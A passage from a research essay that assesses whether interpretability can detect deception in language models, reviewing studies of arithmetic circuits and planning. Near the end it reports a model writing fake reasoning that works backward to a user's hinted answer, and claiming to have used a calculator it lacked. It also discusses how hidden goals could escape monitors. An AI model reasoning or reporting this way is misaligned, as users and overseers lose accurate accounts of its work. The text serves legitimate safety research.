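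Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, they argue, a far simpler model could probably have done the same job. So a short explanation has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. They add that the risks often arise in these cases.

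The comparison of sizes is a persuasive argument against explaining a whole model completely, but a much weaker one against explaining a single behaviour, because that explanation can ignore most of what the weights do. Nor does one person have to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and the arithmetic studies partly support it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas preserved only about three quarters of the neurons' performance. A summary that loses a quarter can still describe well how the model normally adds, but an auditor would want to know what it leaves out.

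Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In one of their examples, researchers found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, responded to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences, but in another collection the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most to quite different sentences. For larger models, they cite Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, this took months of intensive work, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

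Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla gets from the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. They found that 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. The remaining 20% came from many small contributions. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers guessed that these heads identify the letter by its place in the list, for instance as "the second item". Their simplified description of how the heads choose where to attend used only three dimensions per head and worked as well as the full activity on ordinary questions.

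They then changed the questions to see whether the description still worked. Replacing the line breaks with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified description recovered only a third to a half of the loss, their measure of prediction error. (They also tried numbers, but the model itself did badly on those, so that test says little about the explanation.)

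Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that a small change can break the explanation, though other small changes left it intact. Lieberum and colleagues concluded more moderately from the same results that algorithmic tasks can be quite interpretable even when the features behind them are messy. They also expected the differences to matter for predicting what the heads would do with odd labels such as "12CD", which are the kind of unusual case the compression argument is about.

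Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to a similar worry, that faithful explanations of larger systems grow until they are too complex to be useful. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. It doesn't help much that people built them, because training set the weights. The better part of the reply is that researchers can record everything inside a model, change any part, and run it again from the same starting point. But in August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story in which interpretability had made AI safer.

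Part of this dispute is about whether networks contain specific processes that a person could understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the existence of such processes is only an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The arithmetic results give the assumption some support for one narrow task.

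Friedman and Duede (2026) are pessimistic for a different reason. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that attempts to match circuits or directions to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. If they are right, finding a tidy algorithm for addition wouldn't have helped us much in explaining deception either.

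### If everything is a heuristic

The broadest version of premise 3 applies to everything a network does. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a LessWrong post, proposes that it is useful to think of all neural network computation as heuristics feeding into other heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical rule. On this hypothesis, models may well search and plan, but they do so by combining heuristics.

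There are some reasons to expect heuristics to be common. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* suggests that training favours them, because each update makes whatever small change helps most on the current examples. A general method that helps only across many situations may therefore never develop. Nikankin and colleagues also mention that other researchers found many heuristics in a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game. But the person who proposed the hypothesis warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so heuristics will tend to look more common in published work than they are.

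The hypothesis's author is still optimistic about interpretability. The most modest goal in the post is to break a single run of the model into its heuristics and have other language models help sort them. There might be between a thousand and a million heuristics, though the author admits to making up this range. A commenter objects that understanding the pieces may not be enough, since a computer is close to impossible to understand gate by gate even though each logic gate is easy to understand. The author replies that automated tools can do much of the work, and that people probably won't need to keep so many heuristics in mind at once.

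The commenter seems right that understanding each piece doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. The "it's all heuristics" hypothesis is also hard to test, because we can break almost any computation into simple functions if we can use as many as we like. The commenter proposes limits that would make it testable, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it. Such limits might make it practical to follow a chain of heuristics. If we know only that a model is made of heuristics, we can conclude very little about whether anyone could explain deception in it.

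The post also calls it reasonable to assume that different heuristics would be active when a model is deceiving someone and when it isn't, even if the output is the same. If so, a detector could pick up the difference even if nobody had a tidy account of the mechanism. But the heuristics might also differ between kinds of deception, and a detector trained on one kind might then miss the others.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a more dismissive view, that models have only shallow heuristics, and compares it to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that appears intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The paper argues that interpretability research is making this view increasingly hard to defend. That doesn't refute the heuristics hypothesis, because many simple rules feeding into one another can do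 things that none of them could do alone.

### Prediction without shortcuts

Some writers on AI safety forums make the more sweeping claim that the behaviour of advanced AI agents may be computationally irreducible. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Ecologists have argued that many ecosystems are irreducible. If an AI agent acting in the world resembles an ecosystem, researchers can't reliably predict its behaviour by studying its circuits, and the best available test is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.

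This is an argument by analogy, and its proponents claim only that irreducibility is plausible. They also accept that coarse models can make robust predictions of limited scope, much as we can predict the temperature of a gas even though we can't predict the path of each molecule.

Even if the claim is true, it rules out only a shortcut for predicting the agent's future behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's activity while the model runs doesn't need that shortcut, because it checks each step after it happens. It could in principle detect that the model represents a statement as false at the moment the model makes it, even if nobody had predicted the statement. The claim is a bigger problem for certifying a model in advance, which requires knowing what the model will do in situations that haven't arisen yet.

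Addition doesn't provide evidence for irreducibility either. Llama3-8B answered 97% of Nikankin and colleagues' addition prompts correctly, so anyone with a calculator can predict nearly all of its answers without looking inside it, though the other 3% are again difficult to predict. A very simple description can predict a system's behavior even when the mechanism behind it is complicated.

### Does a harder task need a messier mechanism?

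Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a network. This weakens Premise 3, which gets much of its appeal from the thought that if a model makes a mess of something easy, it will make a bigger mess of something hard. The Chinchilla study tested models on picking the letter next to the right answer, which is trivial for a person who knows the answer. The version with seven billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, where guessing would score 25%, and 32% when the researchers judged it by the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller model probably struggled because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network. So how hard a task is for a network depends partly on its training data, and the same may be true of how tidily it performs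 the task.

Addition also has features that favour a messy solution. In most of the experiments, the model had to produce the whole answer in a single run, without writing out intermediate steps. The votes for the answer's rough size and for its last digit don't depend on each other, so training puts little pressure on the model to organise them.

A plan that extends over many words has a different structure. The model has to settle on a target, and then each later word depends on both the text so far and that target:

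next word = f(text so far, target)

The model runs again for each new word, so the target has to be available in every run. The model could store it at an earlier position in the text, where attention heads can read it later, or work it out again at every word. If the model stores the target, researchers have a specific representation to look for. They can test it by replacing the target and checking whether the later words change together to fit the new one. They can't run this test on a collection of votes about a single number.

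None of this requires the rest of the mechanism to be simple. The model might choose its target through hundreds of overlapping rules and turn it into words through hundreds more. In the arithmetic research, for example, Feucht and colleagues could move a sum from an addition prompt into a question about months even though they couldn't fully explain how the neurons had produced it. So a computation that is hard to explain can still produce a result that researchers can identify, and for some safety purposes reading that result may be enough.

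There is also evidence that a longer task can have a more orderly mechanism. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes experiments in which models had to track how a series of instructions rearranged a set of items. The researchers found that the models used one of two identifiable algorithms, and they could use their tools to see when the algorithms would make errors. Models whose algorithm relied more on heuristics did worse on longer sequences. This suggests that heuristics become less adequate as the number of steps grows, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from premise 3. However, unlike deceiving someone, rearranging items is a formal puzzle with exact answers.

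The main objection is that the target might not be in any one place. Suppose a model misleads people about its mistakes. It might have a single representation of the aim "keep this from the user", which many later steps use. Or it might have separate rules that favour reassuring words after a failed test, leaving out details nobody asked about, agreeing with a confident user, and so on. Together these rules could produce a consistent pattern of concealment even though nothing in the model represents concealment. A comment on the LessWrong post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns against assuming that every state of interest has a simple direction just because researchers have found one for refusing requests.

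Deception may also need less internal memory than planning does. Once a model has written a false statement, it can stay consistent with that statement by rereading it in the text. The text doesn't record that the statement is false or what the model gains from it. An auditor would most like to find those two facts inside the model, but consistency alone doesn't prove that the model represents them.

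A loose set of habits, however, should fail in situations for which the model has no suitable rule. If a model adapts its story to new questions and new listeners to serve the same goal, its deception is harder to explain without a shared representation of that goal. So the more strategic the deception, the more likely it seems that the model has such a representation to find. But this is only a tendency, and concealment that comes from habit could still do a lot of harm.

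### A clean core and a long tail

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the transcoder paper and the guide to activation patching, took a middle position in May 2025. He thinks models contain some clean, interpretable structure along with a massive "long tail" of odd heuristics, handlers for special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, lie in the clean part, but says he can't be sure.

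*Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar mixture. It quotes the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who thinks language models form basic hypotheses about how parts of the world work, and adds that current research suggests these work alongside shallower heuristics.

Nanda's guess is plausible because flexible behaviour needs something in common across situations. But even if he is right, the tail could still matter a great deal. A model might have one clean representation that causes it to conceal something, and many obscure rules that determine when that representation becomes active. Researchers could then explain how the model deceives but not predict when it will, which is much like the current state of knowledge about errors in addition.

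Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. His reasons include the tail, the errors of current tools, and the difficulty of proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of protection, and he is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

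### How much should messy addition change anyone's mind?

A finding can be evidence without coming close to settling the question, but the argument from addition depends on one finding being decisive. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that finding should count. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a probability of 0.5 that researchers will be able to explain deception from a model's internals. If deception is explainable, they would have expected addition to turn out messy with probability 0.6. If it isn't, they would have expected this with probability 0.9. After learning that addition is messy, their probability that deception is explainable should be

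(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

The finding should make this person more pessimistic, but not by much. With the same starting point, the result depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods:

| Probability of messy addition if deception is explainable | Probability of messy addition if it is not | Updated probability that deception is explainable |
|---|---|---|
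| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Someone who starts with an even chance that deception can be explained would have to believe that, if it can, the probability of messy addition was only about 0.05 before they could fairly call explaining it hopeless. This is hard to defend. If addition is messy because models do it in a single run by adding up votes, we should expect it to be about equally messy whether or not deception is explainable, and the finding would barely matter. Someone who thinks that training turns every behaviour into a heap of special cases should see a larger difference between the two probabilities. Most of the disagreement about premise 3 is therefore about how likely messy addition is if deception can be explained, and how likely it is if deception can't.

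It would also be a mistake to update on the messiness alone, because researchers learned at the same time that many of the parts are readable. Suppose that, given a messy mechanism, they had a 0.8 chance of finding readable parts if deception is explainable and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. Taking both findings into account gives

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.465 ≈ 0.52

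which is almost exactly where the person started. Other numbers would tip the balance one way or the other, but it would take rather extreme ones for addition to settle the matter. Looking for a stored target in a model that plans is a more direct test, and its result could reasonably move the estimate much further.

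## What have researchers found when they looked for planning inside models?

Lindsey and colleagues found a stored target of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their graph suggested that the model had planned this line, although it could have improvised by choosing each word to suit what came before and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The researchers had expected to see improvisation.

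### A rabbit at the line break

They traced an attribution graph back from the word "rabbit", and important parts of it led to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which helped raise the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. Other groups of features promoted parts of a word's sound, such as the "ab" that "grab" and "rabbit" share. So the model may choose its target through something like the vote it uses for sums, even though the result is a recognisable word.

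The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the "green" feature made "green" more likely wherever it was active, the intervention should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

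The stored word also shaped the words leading up to it. In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promote phrases such as "like a". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The model therefore used both forward and backward planning in this couplet.

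In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," which the model normally continues with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with the first, but both lead sensibly to the new word. Other lines were more strained, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

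The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers supply. There is less evidence that it was already doing this by itself, and that evidence comes from suppressing the model's own plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the transcoder missed the features in the other half or the model wasn't planning. Across prompts of all kinds, they found their graphs satisfying only about a quarter of the time, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample that captures a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

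Researchers outside Anthropic also can't repeat the experiment, because the model's weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *What's the plan?* and add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. They also note that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size. Most later work has therefore used open models and often simpler tools.

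### Why predicting a word doesn't show that the model planned it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if the same internal representation is responsible for both forward and backward planning and the planned word comes later than the next token.

Many earlier studies used a weaker test for planning, which was whether a probe could be trained to predict a later word from the model's current activity. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the sequence.

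Forward planning alone isn't enough either. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and might fail to produce "Austin" later if researchers removed that representation. But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was called, so the model didn't choose it to prepare for "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen also tested how far the activity that predicts a model's output can differ from the activity that causes it. They gave several models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe reading the activity at the last token of the prompt could often predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and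 a perfect classifier scores 1.

They then replaced all the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The patch covered only one position, so information elsewhere in the prompt could have survived it. Still, the stories give little sign of planning. In one, a "small, curious fox" appears in a garage, but that description would fit many other animals.

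Decoding can cover much longer stretches of text than these causal tests, so it is useful for studying larger plans. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph if it holds decodable information about the paragraph before writing it. They saved the activity of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph from it. One method was to paste the activity into a copy of the model with a blank prompt and let the copy write. The other was to train a linear map to convert the activity into a vector that a separate decoder could turn into text.

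To judge the results, they measured how similar each recovered paragraph was to the real one:

| What produced the paragraph | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt only | 0.20 |
| Activity pasted into a blank copy | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and separate decoder | 0.55 |
| The model again, with the full context | 0.82 |

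The activity at the break is thus about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. It reveals the subject much better than the details. The linear map produced text on the same or a related subject 76% of the time, but matched details along with some supporting facts only 3% of the time. Pasting matched such details 15% of the time. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole document at the start, the results were weaker still, and only 24% of cases had even minimal shared detail.

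They also used the pasting method on Gemma-2-9B to find out when information about the next paragraph appears. In pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, similarity to the second subject averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the information seems to appear at the break, with little sign of it earlier.

It is doubtful whether this is planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The prompts asked for documents on particular topics, so a decoder that recovers the topic may be picking up the model's memory of the request. Comparing the result with a blank prompt doesn't rule this out. The pasting method comes closer to a causal test, because the pasted activity changes what the copy writes. However, the copy has only that activity to use, while the original model can use the whole prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the signals they decode affect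 the model's behaviour.

### "An" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small planning problem, because the right article depends on a word that the writer hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and about three quarters of the answers needed "a".

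All five models did well when the answer was "a", but the two smallest did so by writing "a" every time. Larger models did better on "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. The smaller models could often work out the answer but still used the wrong article. In a similar test, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1", but small models wrote "are 1". They could do the subtraction but didn't use its result early enough to choose the verb.

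The researchers then drew an attribution graph for each prompt. In a typical graph, features for "accountant" activated features that raised the score of "an". To test this link, they looked for features that were active just before the article and either promoted the planned word directly or responded strongly to texts containing it. Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an" on prompts it had got right. Boosting them to five times their normal activity made it much better at choosing "an" on prompts it had got wrong. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

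Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the plan matters most when the model has to override its default. This seems plausible, since a model that writes "a" by default can do so without representing the noun that follows.

They also considered two explanations that don't involve planning. First, the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To check this, they boosted the feature while holding all the other features fixed, so that it could only affect the output directly. The effect became much weaker, and the intervention harmed performance as often as it helped. The feature therefore seems to work largely through later features, including those that promote "an". Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That explanation is less plausible for "is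 1 dog left", where the model shows the same kind of planning.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models contain an incomplete version of this mechanism. Boosting their planning features helped them too, and far fewer of these features were active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. This difference explains some of their errors, whereas counting heuristic neurons did not explain errors in addition.

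But the mechanism doesn't extend reliably to other languages. In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). No model produced the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and intervening on planning features had little effect, probably because few of them were active. Chinese has measure words that vary with the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen took ten Chinese sentences and replaced the planning features of one with those of another, which produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases.

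### Where open models keep a rhyme

Completing a couplet requires a model to look further ahead than choosing an article does. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the opening lines of 985 couplets, on subjects such as friendship and the weather, and had them write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page".

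Its usual method looks more improvised than Claude 3.5 Haiku's in the rabbit example. The model begins the second line with little sign of a target. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads carry the sound of the rhyme forward, and the model picks a word that matches it. When the researchers boosted these features, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. When they suppressed them, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed.

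The researchers also steered the models towards a different rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for a new sound. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines ended with an exact rhyme for the new sound, and up to 60% had at least the right vowel. Since the 14-billion-parameter model produces exact rhymes only 60% of the time without steering, these results are fairly good evidence for forward planning.

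To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the earlier words in the steered lines prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one, then had the model complete each line while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. Without steering, it completed the steered lines with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. So steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but those words didn't lead towards the new rhyme.

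In some couplets, the model prepared only a few words ahead. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the model was continuing a simple story, it could produce fitting phrases like "had a recurring dream". But even the largest model used the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to suit it in only about 10% of attempts.

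Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and activation patching to study where models store information about a rhyme, testing Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In many models, the probes could predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break, and the signal there was stronger in larger models. But in ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

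For the causal test, they used pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied activity from one prompt into the other, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took on the copied rhyme. In one successful case, "She felt a sudden sense of fright" led to a line ending in "appear". These are the results for four of the models when the researchers patched every layer:

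| Model | Line takes the copied rhyme after patching at the rhyme word | After patching at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break. The other models keep relying on the rhyme word itself. In several of them, a probe could still have read the rhyme from the break, which would have wrongly suggested that the model uses a plan there. The break may hold this information simply because attention heads at that position attended to the word before it.

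In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break partway through the network. Patching single layers at the rhyme word stops working well at around layer 30 of 62, which is about where patching at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, but when they used all five to carry a new rhyme to the break, the second line took on that rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing everything at the break in the best single layer worked 63% of the time. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the best layer's success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui also didn't test whether the words before the rhyme set it up, so their results concern only forward planning.

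Maar and colleagues are more confident that planning is common. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They steered each model at a single token near the end of the first line by adding

1.5 × (average activity on lines with the new rhyme − average activity on lines with the old rhyme)

Steering made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The words leading up to the rhyme could change as well. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering models towards a different answer to a question had similar effects. These tests used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart".

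The steering results may not show planning, because in most of these models steering worked best at the last word of the first line. A model that doesn't plan, and only refers back to that word when it has to produce the rhyme, would also rhyme differently if steered there. Ma and Rui's patching suggests that most of the open models they tested do something like this.

Maar and colleagues tested separately for backward planning. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line again. Without the first line, the model could recover the rhyme only if the remaining words pointed to it. Every model recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. A shared subject could account for some of this, since a couplet about a bird is likely to mention singing, but "bathed in a golden" does seem to lead up to "light".

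These findings conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they appear to. Having a model complete a line without its first half can detect even a slight push towards a rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered words help when the model can still see the first line. Many models may prepare their rhymes a little, while strong preparation like that in the rabbit couplet may be much rarer. The most direct comparison supports this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports giving the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no planning features. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last word.

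### Plans in short programs

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in code, where the beginning of a program often has to fit its ending. They count a feature as a planning feature if it promotes a token that the model will write later, and if suppressing it removes that later token and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. They excluded cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or where suppression turned the output into nonsense.

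They applied this method to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. (Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.) They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36, more than half, got neither label.

In one planned solution, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a 1 to select that element. A feature promoting "1" was active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, eight tokens before "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

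Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), using a formula that contains n + 2. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write this "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find". But "find" is about the eighteenth token of the prompt, and the prompt apparently hasn't yet named the number to compute. The model can't attend to later tokens, so the activity at "find" can't depend on the formula for a number named afterwards. Suppressing the feature still changed the program, which suggests that a feature can pass both criteria without being part of a plan.

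The researchers then gave the 24 labelled problems to the base version of the model, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. After the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose between plans it could already make. The sample is small, though, and the planned problems may have been harder.

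### From a few words to a long task

These experiments count against the idea that harder behaviours must have mechanisms at least as messy as addition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could identify the planned word before the model wrote it and replace it with another, and the model then mostly wrote lines that led to the replacement. This planning mechanism is at least as readable as the same model's arithmetic, and it is more useful for control because one intervention changed several later words in a sensible way. This is a clear counterexample to the view that messy addition makes explaining such behaviour hopeless.

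Researchers probably won't find one planning mechanism that they could monitor everywhere. Hanna and Ameisen found a common pattern, in which features for the planned word activate others that prepare for it. But models use different circuits for articles and couplets, and the same model may plan for one and not the other. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because a model learns to plan wherever planning most reduces its training error, and so acquires separate planning abilities one by one.

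An active feature also doesn't show on its own that the model has a plan. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the "accountant" feature appears to represent accountants in general and isn't specific to planning. An auditor who saw it active would still need to work out whether the model was going to write "accountant" or had just read about one. In the experiments, researchers could check the feature against the finished text, but an auditor who wants to stop a harmful plan would have to work this out before the text is finished.

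The biggest gap is that these studies mostly cover short spans of text. The choice of "an" in "an accountant" depends on the very next word, and the rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Only the ParaScopes experiments covered whole paragraphs, and their evidence is mostly from decoding. The AI agents of 2026 can write code, run it, read the results and change course many times in a single task. Such an agent's goal may be a state of affairs that no particular word expresses, such as a program that passes its tests.

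Agents often write down plans that anyone can read. A long-range aim that an agent leaves out of its written reasoning is a harder case for safety. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a hidden goal might drive a model's behaviour without producing any single revealing word that researchers could trace back from. They suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's activity that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing back to find what caused it. Current methods allow this, but they note that few researchers have tried it.

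Larger models may also plan more than the open models in these studies. In ordinary training, a model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake does little harm to that prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning helps a model more when it learns by reinforcement from its own outputs, because it has to continue from its own mistakes. They found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, but planning improved with model size. Few transcoders exist for large open models, so outside researchers are least able to look for long-range planning in the models most likely to do it.

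## Have hidden goals or dishonest reasoning been traced inside a model?

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adjusted its written reasoning to suit the user when they gave it a problem containing a cosine it couldn't calculate. Its wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, by contrast, served no purpose.

### Working backwards from a hint

The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models often write before an answer, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.

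In the graph, features for the 4 in the user's hint combined with features for the 5 that the model was about to multiply by, and activated features for 4 / 5 = 0.8. So the model started from the answer the user expected, worked backward to the intermediate value of 0.8, and presented it as the result of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

They compared it with a problem that replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64. There the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which is 8, and using it to get 0.8. The model wrote the same number in both cases, but it used the calculation it described only in the square-root problem.

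To test the graph for the cosine problem, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8, and suppressing those for 4 / 5 = 0.8 made the model less likely to begin the number with an 8. When the researchers changed the answer in the hint, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. On the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This last test doesn't require looking inside the model, but the graph gave the researchers a reason to try it and a prediction about the result.

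Lindsey and colleagues already had a good guess about what they would find, and they call the example somewhat artificial. An auditor looking for dishonest reasoning in ordinary use wouldn't know which prompts to examine. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint, though the researchers suspect that features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) play a part. The false step helped the model agree with the user, but nobody showed that the model represented the step as false, so this may not be strategic deception.

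Showing that a model used a hint is also easier than showing that it did no calculation. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the cosine problem without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing, but they couldn't rule out a computation that their transcoder didn't capture.

Motivated reasoning also occurs beyond this one prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one of the options. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from the models' activity before the models had written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned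 models often settle on an answer before they start to reason in writing. That isn't dishonest in itself, since people also explain answers they already know, but an auditor would still need to find out what determined the answer, as the graph made possible for the cosine.

### A model that secretly pleases its graders

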